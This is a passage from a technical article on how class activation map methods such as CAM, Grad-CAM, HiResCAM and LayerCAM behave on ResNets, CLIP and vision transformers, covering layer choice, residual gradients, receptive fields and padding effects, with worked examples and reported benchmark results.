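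After training SimCLR, researchers often replace its projection head with a single linear layer trained on the pooled features. This is the kind of head CAM requires, so the map is exact, but only for the new classifier's scores.

### Attention pooling in CLIP's ResNets

A network can also keep the convolutional part of a ResNet and replace the plain average with a weighted one. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained to predict which caption belongs to which image (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "A photo of a dog".

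Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet to embed the image. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, describe its last step, attention pooling. The network treats each cell of the last feature maps as a vector and adds one more vector, the mean of all the cells. It also adds a learned code for position to each vector. Several attention units then each take their own weighted average. The embedding is

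Σ_h Σ_i a_i^h z_i W^h,

where z_i is the vector for location i, W^h is a fixed matrix that belongs to attention unit h, and a_i^h is the weight that the unit gives to that location. Each unit's weights add up to 1.

The network computes the attention weights from the image, through a softmax, so the terms are not exact contributions. They would be if the weights were fixed, as with a flattened head, and Bu and Gandelsman treat them that way to outline objects. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), which uses a similar pooling step to evaluate image encoders, notes that this step makes the operation "not strictly linear".

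Suppose two cells have values of 2 and 1 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 1.75, of which the first cell's term is 1.5. Setting the first cell's features to zero also changes its attention weight. If both weights became 0.5, the output would be 0.5, a fall of 1.25 instead of 1.5, because the second cell's weight would have increased. The extra vector makes it harder still to divide the output among the cells, because it is a mean that includes every cell.

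CAM has no fixed channel weights to use here. Grad-CAM can still compute a map, but the gradients vary from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM loses this variation by averaging them. HiResCAM keeps the variation, but its values still describe the effect of small changes to a cell, not the effect of removing the whole cell.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, compared maps for CLIP's ResNet-50 on example images. Grad-CAM highlighted much the same objects as their method but with more background noise. Their method multiplies each location's features by channel weights, taken from the gradient at the attention layer's output, and by a weight for the location. They found the attention weights too sparse to make a useful map, so for the location weight they used a looser measure of similarity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This makes the map more readable, but it no longer uses the network's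 attention weights.

Directly comparing each location with the text also works badly. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) found that CLIP's raw prediction maps tend to favour the background over the object, and traced the problem to the pooling step.

There are other cases besides CLIP. *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the final average pooling of any convolutional network with an attention layer. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes fixed pooling, such as global average pooling, as standard in convolutional networks, and says SimPool replaces it with trainable attention. A model called "ResNet-50" therefore may not have a CAM head.

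### Vision transformers with a class token

Vision transformers are also built from residual blocks, but they use attention in place of most or all convolutions. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a token, a list of numbers. Many designs add a class token, which represents no patch and collects information from the other tokens. Cheng (2025) notes that the final linear layer of ViT, the original vision transformer, takes only this token as input, whereas convolutional networks pool over the whole grid.

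The patch tokens that leave the last block therefore have no effect on the class score. The gradient of the score with respect to them is exactly zero, so both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a blank map. The map is correct for those tokens, but it does not mean that the network ignored the image, because the patches had already influenced the class token through attention.

MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, a guide for another software library, advises against using the last attention block's output as the target layer in these networks. For ViT, it suggests a normalisation layer at the start of that block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token, and pytorch-grad-cam recommends the same position. Zhao and colleagues instead used the output of the second-to-last layer when they applied Grad-CAM to CLIP's vision transformer, and found that the map often highlighted unrelated points.

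Computing the map at an earlier position provides usable gradients, but the map is still not exact. The patch tokens affect the score through the last block's attention and the layers after it, which are not linear.

### The convolution branch and the block's output

A map can also be wrong on a ResNet with a CAM head if the software reads activations from the wrong point in the network. Users often look for "the last convolutional layer", as descriptions of Grad-CAM recommend. In VGG-16, that layer's output passes through a ReLU and a pooling step to the head. In a ResNet, the last convolution is part of the branch that computes F(x). The network then adds the block's input x, so the head receives ReLU(x + F(x)).

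The table shows four cells of one channel whose class weight is 1. It leaves out the factor 1/N, which is the same for every cell.

| Cell | Block input x | Branch F(x) | Block output | Contribution to the score | HiResCAM on the branch | Branch map after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

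Only cell B appears in the branch's map, although it contributes less than A or C. Cell C contributes the most, but its whole value arrives through the skip connection. Cell A is missing because the branch reduced its value, from 5 to 2.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM no longer give the same map on the branch either. The ReLU after the addition is off at cell D, so the slope is 0 there and 1 at the other three cells. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.75 and gives the cells −2.25, 0.75, 0 and −2.25. If the two methods differ on a standard ResNet, the software may therefore be reading the wrong layer.

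In *Which conv layer should be selected as the last conv layer*, a question on the forum of the MXNet deep learning library, the user 7oud describes what looks like this mistake. The maps were sensible for VGG-16 but looked abnormal for a version of ResNet-50, where the script read the third convolution of the final block. A reply explained that a residual block computes only a change to the feature maps, and suggested applying Grad-CAM just before global average pooling. This required modifying the script, which accepted only convolutional layers. Nobody in the thread reports that the change solved the problem, and the user's pixel-level gradient images were also unclear, so the choice of layer may not have been the only problem.

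pytorch-grad-cam makes it easier to choose the right layer. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, it recommends the whole last block as the target, so the maps it records include the skip connection. *Improving Explainability of Image Classification in Scenarios with Class Overlap* (2020), which applies CAM to diagnosing COVID-19 and pneumonia, takes its 2,048 maps from the activation layer immediately before global average pooling.

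Where the final ReLU is on, the branch's value multiplied by the channel's weight is the amount by which the last block changed that cell's contribution. At cell A, the block lowered the contribution from 5 to 2, so the product is −3.

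## Earlier layers of a residual network

On a standard ResNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are guaranteed to agree only at the last feature maps. In ResNet-50 those maps are 7 by 7, so a user who wants more detail may try Grad-CAM one stage earlier, where they are 14 by 14, or two stages earlier, where they are 28 by 28. Grad-CAM can be computed at these stages because gradients exist at every layer, but the resulting heatmaps are much worse.

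### The break at the downsampling blocks

Selvaraju and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps at different depths of a 200-layer ResNet, using pictures of a cat next to a dog. In every residual block of the last stage, the map for each animal's class marked the right animal. In earlier stages, before a downsampling block, the maps did not locate the animal. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 gave similar results. In a question-answering network built on a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and more where the dimensions shrank.

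The same paper shows maps for VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have no skip connections. Their maps for "tiger cat" also became progressively worse at shallower layers. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this to shallow layers having smaller receptive fields and responding to local features. A channel that detects edges, for example, will be active on the cat, the dog and the sofa. This also applies to a ResNet, so the decline is not peculiar to residual networks. The stepped pattern of decline in the ResNets may be peculiar to them, since the decline in VGG-16 is gradual, but this comparison rests on a few example pictures judged by eye.

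The steps plausibly arise because each block within a stage only adds a correction, often a small one, to existing channels. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet and left the skip connections in place. The error on CIFAR-10 changed noticeably only when the deleted block was a downsampling block, and even then only modestly. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance.

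The projection at a stage boundary mixes the channels. In a preliminary look at ResNet-50, Chu and colleagues found that a channel before the boundary usually had more than one counterpart after it, and that these counterparts then diverged. They also found few matching channels between two neighbouring layers of AlexNet. In a plain network, every layer mixes the channels in this way, which would explain a gradual decline. Neither group tested this explanation on Grad-CAM maps.

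### What a residual block does to the gradient

With a CAM head, the class score has the same gradient, w_k/N, at every cell of channel k in the last feature maps, but one block earlier the gradient varies across the cells of a channel.

Leave aside the ReLU after the addition, so that the block computes y = x + F(x). A small change dx in the input changes the output by dx + F′(x)dx, or (I + F′(x))dx. Here I is the identity, which passes the change on as it is, and F′(x) is the table of slopes of F's outputs with respect to its inputs. If g is the row of slopes of the class score with respect to y, the chain rule gives the slopes with respect to x:

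g(I + F′(x)) = g + gF′(x).

The term g comes through the skip connection and is still uniform within each channel, but gF′(x) varies between cells because F contains ReLUs that are active at some cells and not others, depending on the image.

For example, a single channel could have two cells and a class weight of 1, and the block could compute F(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 3) at each cell.

| Quantity | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
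|---|---|---|---|
| Block input x | 4 | 2 | – |
| F(x) | 2 | 0 | – |
| Block output y | 6 | 2 | – |
| Contribution to the score, y/2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Slope of the score with respect to x | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Grad-CAM at x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| HiResCAM at x | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The score is 4. Setting the first cell of x to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1, so the first cell should count as three times as important. Grad-CAM averages the two slopes to 1, which makes the first cell only twice as important as the second. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own slope, which makes the first cell six times as important, because the slope does not reflect the 3 that the block subtracts before its ReLU.

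Neither CAM nor Grad-CAM is exact at an earlier layer, even on a network with a CAM head, because the blocks after that layer act as part of the head and contain hidden layers. The 3 by 3 convolutions in real blocks also combine neighbouring cells, so the score no longer separates into one contribution per cell.

### From one block to 2ⁿ paths

Going back through n blocks multiplies n of these factors:

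g(I + F′_n)(I + F′_{n−1}) ⋯ (I + F′_1).

For two blocks, the product of the factors is I + F′_1 + F′_2 + F′_2F′_1. Each of the four terms corresponds to one path through the network, since the gradient can pass through each block's layers or skip them. Every further block doubles the number of terms, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Veit and colleagues derive the same count for networks with no ReLU after the addition, by expanding the network's output instead of its gradient.

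In ResNet-50, three blocks lie between the last maps of stage 4 and the head, so there are 8 paths through or around them. From the end of stage 3, there are nine blocks and 512 paths. In each case, only the path that skips every block could carry CAM's uniform gradient back unchanged.

In a standard ResNet, even the skip connection does not pass the gradient back unchanged. The ReLU after each addition stops the gradient wherever the block's output is zero. In a downsampling block, a projection W replaces the identity I. W is a 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2, so it reads only one cell in each 2 by 2 square. The other three-quarters of the cells get no gradient through the skip connection and can affect the score only through F, if at all. This irregularity appears exactly where Selvaraju and colleagues saw the maps break down, but they did not measure how much it contributes.

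Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient reaches the start of a 54-block network along paths of different lengths. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with path length, so almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. A network trained using only these short paths had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, but the difference is not statistically significant.

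These numbers come from training gradients on small images, so they may not hold for a heat map on ImageNet. Still, they suggest that the uniform path contributes very little far from the head, and that most of the gradient there has passed through the ReLUs of several blocks.

### Shattered gradients

*Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) attributes Grad-CAM's poor maps at earlier layers to "shattered gradients". The term comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), which studied how similar a network's gradients are for different inputs.

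"The Shattered Gradients Problem" starts with a simple model that has one input, one output and 200 units in each hidden layer, and computes its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With a single hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers and no skip connections, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next. A 50-layer residual version fell between the two.

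Balduzzi and colleagues then proved formulas for how fast the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs falls as the number of layers L grows. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, recentres and rescales the values of each channel. The table shows the formulas' values at two depths.

| Network | Correlation | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
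| Residual, without batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | 0.06 | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Residual, with batch normalisation | roughly 1/√L | 0.3 | 0.14 |

Experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. At 50 layers, the residual network's gradients still had visible structure, but the plain network's did not.

Skip connections, especially when combined with batch normalisation, reduce gradient shattering rather than cause it. Depth could still be a problem, since a 200-layer ResNet has far more layers than VGG-16.

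It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to heat maps. They cover fully connected networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The correlations are between different inputs, whereas Grad-CAM's averaging goes wrong when slopes differ between cells of the same feature map. The two are probably related, because a convolutional network applies the same filters to a different patch at each cell, but the theorems don't prove that they are.

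Lee and colleagues offer more direct evidence, though only from one photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. In the last stage, the channels with the largest Grad-CAM weights all marked the fish. One stage earlier, the weights were noisy and nearly flat across channels, and even the channel with the largest weight missed the fish. This shows that the weights in the earlier stage were uninformative, but it doesn't show that shattering was the cause.

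### Tests on grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compared explanation methods at several network depths. They took four ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, joined them into a 2 by 2 grid, and drew a map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of the map's positive values that fall inside that photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

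The original paper tested VGG11 and ResNet-18 at the input image, a middle layer and the last layer. The middle layer was the fifth of VGG11's eight convolutions and stage 3 of ResNet-18. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds VGG19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and the ResNet variants ResNeXt and Wide ResNet.

In all seven networks, Grad-CAM located the right photograph well near the last layer but poorly at other depths, and very poorly at early layers. At the input of VGG11, it highlighted edges in all four photographs, and its median score was below that of a uniform map. VGG11, VGG19 and GoogLeNet have no skip connections, so this is good evidence that the decline at earlier layers does not depend on skip connections.

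A map can score low on these grids and still be correct, because all four photographs can influence the class score. If two of them show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which the network processes each photograph separately, with a separate head for each. The other three photographs then cannot affect the score, so anything the map highlights in them is wrong. To make the test harder, they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners.

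Here Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class even at the last layer, including on the ResNets. Their residual blocks are the same as before, but the proof that Grad-CAM is exact at that layer no longer applies, because it assumes that the head averages over the whole grid and each new head averages over only one photograph. A channel's slope is w_k/n in the n cells of that photograph and 0 in the other three photographs. Grad-CAM averages this to w_k/(4n) and applies it everywhere, so if the two photographs activate the channels equally, each gets the same share of the map.

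In this version of the test, element-wise weighting scored nearly perfectly at every depth, much as HiResCAM did on the VGG with the disconnected strip. On the ordinary grids, it matched Grad-CAM at the last layer but did poorly at the middle layer and at the input, where the maps were noisy.

In their experiments, blurring the noisy element-wise maps at the input greatly improved them on VGG11 but hardly helped on ResNet-18. Before blurring, the rank correlation between the maps' scores and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer was 0.27 on VGG11 and 0.14 on ResNet-18. With a blur 65 pixels wide, it rose to 0.49 on VGG11 but only 0.18 on ResNet-18. This difference does not necessarily show a weakness of residual networks.

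Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, which their VGG11 lacked, was the cause. Batch normalisation centres values on zero, so it can turn a positive contribution negative, and neighbouring contributions then cancel when the blur adds them up. When they repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring brought no systematic improvement either. VGG19 gave the same result. Anyone comparing a ResNet with a VGG that lacks batch normalisation can therefore mistake an effect of batch normalisation for an effect of skip connections.

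Rao and colleagues point out that the grids can show when a map marks the wrong photograph, but not whether a map on the right photograph marks the right parts within it.

### LayerCAM

Several methods aim to give usable maps at earlier layers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, give each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but set negative gradients to zero:

L(x, y) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(g_k(x, y)) f_k(x, y)).

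A map combined from several layers takes the rough position of the object from the deep layers and fine detail from the shallow ones.

In the two-cell example above, both slopes are positive, so LayerCAM gives the same values as HiResCAM (6 and 1) and has the same error. Like the software variant of element-wise Grad-CAM, it discards evidence against the class.

In tests by Rao and colleagues, LayerCAM scored nearly perfectly on the disconnected grids because it does not average the gradients. On the ordinary grids, its maps at the input of VGG11 were weak and noisy, much like those of plain element-wise weighting. LayerCAM was also the only method in its family that did not consistently improve from the input to the last layer.

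### Relevance-CAM

Lee and colleagues keep one weight per channel but replace the gradient with relevance, a quantity computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the class score and passes it backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −4, the inputs get relevances of 4, 2 and 0.

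To separate the chosen class from the others, Relevance-CAM starts every other class with a small negative relevance. With 1,000 classes and a score of 10 for the chosen class, each of the other 999 starts at about −0.01. A channel's weight is the sum of the relevance over its cells.

Lee and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet images, counting only those the network had classified correctly. They kept the half of each image with the highest map values and measured the average drop in the network's confidence, in percent. The 28 by 28 maps come from the end of stage 3 in ResNet-50 and from the third pooling layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation.

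| Method | ResNet-50, 7 × 7 | ResNet-50, 28 × 28 | VGG-16, 7 × 7 | VGG-16, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23.13 | 74.91 | 23.15 | 85.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.03 | 71.15 | 22.98 | 86.77 |
| Score-CAM | 21.89 | 56.59 | 21.22 | 76.11 |
| Relevance-CAM | 21.53 | 39.02 | 22.42 | 72.25 |

At the last layer, the methods hardly differ. At the earlier layer, Grad-CAM does badly on both networks, and worse on VGG-16. The networks are fairly well matched for this comparison, because both use batch normalisation and both grids are the same size. ResNet-50 also has many more layers after that point, with 27 convolutions on its main branch compared with 6 convolutions and 3 fully connected layers in VGG-16. If skip connections caused the poor maps, ResNet-50 should have done worse than VGG-16.

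Noisy gradients can't be the whole explanation, because Score-CAM uses no gradients and its average drop on ResNet-50 in the table still rises from 21.89% to 56.59%. Much of Grad-CAM's loss on ResNet-50 must come from choosing poor weights, not just from applying one weight to the whole map, since Relevance-CAM also uses a single weight per channel and does far better. On VGG-16, better weights help much less.

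Lee and colleagues conclude that the early layers of ResNet-50 already extract class-specific features. In one picture, the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" separated the two animals from the first group of blocks onwards. This conclusion may credit the early layers with too much, because the weights used in their maps depend on all the layers after them. If a channel responds to stripes and the later layers use stripes to recognise zebras, the channel will get a large weight and the map will mark the zebra, even though the channel responds equally to a striped shirt. In another picture, of a magpie on a bar, the maps from the last two groups marked only the bird, but the map from the group before them began to include the bar.

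A small average drop does not show that each cell has the right value, here or in Score-CAM's own tests. Relevance-CAM's values have no simple relation to the score, because the method multiplies the activations by relevance that already reflects them.

### FG-CAM

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) introduces FG-CAM, a method that computes weights only at the last convolutional layer, where channel-wide weights work best. FG-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight as usual, then passes the values of the individual cells back one layer at a time, using the same rule as in the example with relevances of 4 and 2. When it reaches the required resolution, it adds up the channels. The weights can come from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or any other method of this type.

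Qiu and colleagues report results for VGG-16 with batch normalisation, again as the average drop in confidence when half the image remains. The values are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | 14 × 14 | 28 × 28 | 56 × 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.53 | 72.89 | 83.80 |
| Score-CAM | 32.63 | 51.24 | 57.06 |
| LayerCAM | 24.25 | 27.32 | 30.76 |
| FG-CAM with Score-CAM weights | 21.13 | 22.63 | 23.50 |
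| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.69 | 19.55 | 19.65 |

Qiu and colleagues filled the removed half with heavily blurred pixels, and the exact numbers depend on such choices. At the 28 by 28 layer of the same network, Grad-CAM's average drop is 72.89% in their test and 85.43% in Lee and colleagues' test. Within the table, though, Grad-CAM deteriorates quickly, LayerCAM slowly and FG-CAM hardly at all.

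FG-CAM is stable because its finer map only redistributes values fixed at the last layer. On a ResNet with a CAM head, only those starting values would be exact, because the redistribution rule ignores inputs with negative weights and a different rule would divide the same values differently.

Relevance propagation's scores on the photograph grids changed sharply when Rao and colleagues varied how strongly its rule favoured positive contributions. They also note that two networks computing the same function can receive different relevances, for instance when the software merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring convolution instead of treating it as a separate layer. ResNets have batch normalisation throughout, so a map from Relevance-CAM or FG-CAM can depend on how the software handles it.

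## From a cell of the feature map to a region of the image

On a ResNet with a CAM head, the class activation map divides the class score exactly among the 49 cells of the last feature maps. The heat map then spreads each cell's share over the 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, on the assumption that the cell's value comes from those pixels. If much of the value comes from elsewhere in the image, a hot spot can highlight the wrong region even though the cell's share of the score is correct.

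### The arithmetic of receptive fields

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate the width of a cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, by working backwards from the last layer. Let r_l be the number of neighbouring positions, along one side of layer l's output, that can affect the chosen cell. At the last layer this number is 1. Going back through a layer whose filter is k_l wide and moves s_l positions at a time gives

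r_{l−1} = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l).

If three 3 by 3 convolutions have strides of 1, 2 and 1, one cell of the output can depend on a square of 9 by 9 pixels. Going back through the last convolution gives a width of 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, the middle one gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, and the first gives 1 × 7 + 2 = 9. The width grows quickly in deep networks because they have several layers with a stride of 2, and each roughly doubles the width found so far.

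The table gives the receptive field widths that Araujo and colleagues calculated for the 7 by 7 maps of four networks. The last column follows from their formula for the position of each field.

| Network | Width of the receptive field, in pixels | Part of a 224 by 224 image that can affect the top left cell |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 122 by 122 pixels |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | the whole image |
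| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | the whole image |
| ResNet-152 | 1,507 | the whole image |

All three ResNets have receptive fields wider than the image. In ResNet-50, the field of the top left cell runs from pixel −239 to pixel 243 along each axis, where pixel 0 is the first in the image and negative positions lie in the padding. The field of the bottom right cell runs from −47 to 435. Every pixel can therefore affect all 49 cells. VGG-16's field is slightly narrower than the image, so the bottom right corner can't affect the top left cell. The region that can affect that cell still has nearly 15 times the area of the square that the heat map colours for it.

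These widths are for the longest route through each network. A ResNet also has shorter routes, because information can skip any block. The route through ResNet-50 that skips every block passes through only the first convolution, the max pooling and the projections, and the same formula gives it a field of 11 by 11 pixels. A cell's value therefore mixes very local information with information from the whole picture, and the width of the field doesn't show how much of each the value contains.

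### Influence near the centre

The usual defence of enlarging the map is that most pixels in a receptive field hardly affect the cell's value. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of a cell's value with respect to that pixel. They call the region where this influence is not negligible the effective receptive field.

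The centre has an advantage because more paths connect it to the output. In a stack of three convolutions, each three positions wide with a stride of 1, seven pixels along a line can affect the output. From one end of the line to the other, they have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are 1, a pixel's number of paths is also the slope of the output with respect to that pixel.

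As the number of layers n grows, this pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. For filters of width k with equal weights, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 3 by 3 filters, going from 6 layers to 24 widens the receptive field from 13 pixels to 49 but only doubles the standard deviation, from 2 pixels to 4.

Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights and, with some simplifying assumptions, to ReLUs. In their experiments, the effective size grew as the number of layers to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) derives the same shape and rate of growth from a different theory.

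According to the analysis by Luo and colleagues, skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller, which is consistent with the short routes described above. In this respect, a residual network should suit heat maps better than a plain network of the same depth.

Training enlarges the effective receptive field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 16 residual blocks to label every pixel of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field was only about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards. In a second ResNet, trained to classify the 32 by 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10, the effective field also grew markedly but never filled the image.

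This defence only partly succeeds. A diameter of 150 pixels is far less than 505, but neighbouring cells in that network are 16 pixels apart, so the region of real influence was still about nine cells wide. A heat map that colours one square per cell, or blends it with its neighbours, looks much more precise than that. The measurements also cover only the central cell of the grid. They give the typical pattern over many inputs, and the pattern for a particular picture can be quite different. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), which also reports a Gaussian shape, had to add up gradients over a large amount of data to get a clean Gaussian.

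### Silencing one cell at a time

Zhang and Günther studied one cell of the last feature maps in one image at a time. They altered the image in 500 small steps, each following the gradient, to push all of the cell's channels towards zero, and ignored the effect on the other cells. The pixels that changed most are the ones to which the cell was most sensitive. Zhang and Günther drew them as a slightly blurred heat map, with a white border around the pixels beneath the cell.

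In a ResNet-101 given a photograph of a bear, some cells of the feature map depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear. Others depended on areas stretching across the body and into the background.

Zhang and Günther took one face in profile and silenced the top row of grid cells in face-recognition IResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers. In the 34-layer network, each cell drew on a fairly fixed local area, but in the two deeper networks, the top cells drew on the centre of the face. A heat map that marked those cells would colour the forehead or the background above it, although the information came from around the nose.

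Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging the map is unreliable in deep networks. Their evidence is visual and rests on few images. They publish pictures for the remaining cells and for two more ImageNet classifiers, but do not measure how far a cell's influences lie from its own square, so the study does not show whether the bear's diffuse cells are typical. They also rescale each picture to the same maximum, which makes a cell that contributed almost nothing look as important as one that determined the prediction.

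The result for faces also may not apply to ordinary classifiers. The face networks have flattened heads, which can learn separate weights for the top row of cells and use those cells for anything that helps, whereas a head with average pooling applies the same weights at every position.

The findings don't contradict those of Luo and colleagues, who examined only a central cell. The receptive field of a cell in the top row extends far above the image, where there is only padding, so any image content it uses from outside its own square must come from the sides or below. Deeper networks have wider receptive fields, so this shift can be larger.

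In Karjauv's experiment on ResNet-50, covering the object removed the right class from the cells outside it in roughly 6% of the images, so in those images a cell beside the object was probably responding to the object itself. By this rough measure, the error matters for heat maps but would not make most of them useless.

### What zero padding adds to the feature maps

When a 3 by 3 filter is centred on a pixel at the border, part of it extends past the edge. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which keeps the feature maps from shrinking at every layer. The zeros also give later layers information about where the edge is.

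In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020), Islam, Jia and Bruce tested how much of this information survives. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one extra convolution on the frozen features to predict how far each location was from the left edge of the image. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and true positions.

| Input to the extra convolution | Photographs | All-black images |
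|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the image | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Features of VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Features of ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A black image contains no information about position, so the network must have supplied it. When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG-16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. Removing the padding may have caused part of this fall by damaging the network's features in general, because they kept weights learned with padding. But adding two rows of zeros around the input of the extra convolution, with no pretrained network, raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.40. They could not remove the padding from a ResNet, because a block's output would no longer match the size of its input.

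A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), reports that networks without padding do not encode position. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes individual filters that respond to padding and argues that the vast majority of networks trained with constant padding probably contain them.

A cell's value can therefore depend partly on its position. CAM would still correctly give that cell's contribution to the class score, but a viewer who saw a warm patch near the image border would look for its cause in the objects there, even though the border itself might be responsible.

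Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced these effects through a network that detects traffic lights. They fed it a blank image and averaged the feature maps of each layer. The average was uniform in the first layer and, in the second, uniform except for a border one position wide. The border thickened from layer to layer, and further on lines spread towards the middle. When a clearly visible traffic light lay in one of the affected bands, the network gave it a score of only 7%, and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score. After retraining with mirrored pixels in place of zeros, the detector's average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0%, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.5.

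Alsallakh and colleagues note that an ImageNet classifier should be less affected, because most objects in ImageNet are away from the edges of the image. They did not examine heat maps, so the size of the effect on CAM is unknown.

### A shift in the maps of ResNets

The padding in standard ResNets is also uneven. Suppose a filter three positions wide moves along a row of six numbers with a stride of 2, and the row has one zero added at each end. The filter's three stops cover the left zero and numbers 1 and 2, then numbers 2 to 4, then numbers 4 to 6. It never reaches the zero on the right. With seven numbers, it would make a fourth stop and use both zeros.

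Alsallakh and colleagues show that when the image is 224 pixels wide, only the padding at the top and left has any effect at all five of a ResNet's downsampling steps. Pixels at the bottom and right then have fewer paths to the output. An image width of 225 avoids the problem. Retraining ResNet-50 at that size made its filters more symmetrical and raised its top-1 accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

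The uneven padding matters for heat maps because it shifts the receptive fields relative to the squares. The formulas of Araujo and colleagues put the centres of VGG-16's fields at pixels 15.5, 47.5 and so on up to 207.5, which are the exact centres of the 32-pixel squares. VGG-16 reduces its maps with 2 by 2 pooling, which needs no padding. In ResNet-50, the field centres are at pixels 2, 34 and so on up to 194. If influence is strongest at the centre of the field, ordinary enlargement draws every cell about 13 pixels too far right and down.

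This shift is less than half the width of a cell and hard to notice on a large object. It could matter to someone using the map to decide which of two small neighbouring details the network relied on. The exact shift depends on how the software pads each layer, and the learned weights can also move the point of strongest influence away from the centre.

### BagNets and the price of local evidence

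If a network's receptive fields are small, each cell of its feature map depends only on the pixels around it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such networks by replacing most of the 3 by 3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 convolutions, which do not widen the field. They called the networks BagNets because each one treats an image as an unordered bag of small patches. The versions with fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels all keep the CAM head.

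A BagNet's class activation map is exact over the image as well as over the cells, because each value depends only on a small, known patch. Brendel and Bethge contrast this with ordinary CAM, whose features come from the whole image, so it is unclear how the map relates to the pixels.

The table compares their top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with that of an ordinary ResNet-50, which Alsallakh and colleagues trained.

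| Network | Width of the region that can affect a cell | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.5 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 87.6 |
| ResNet-50 | the whole image | 92.5 |

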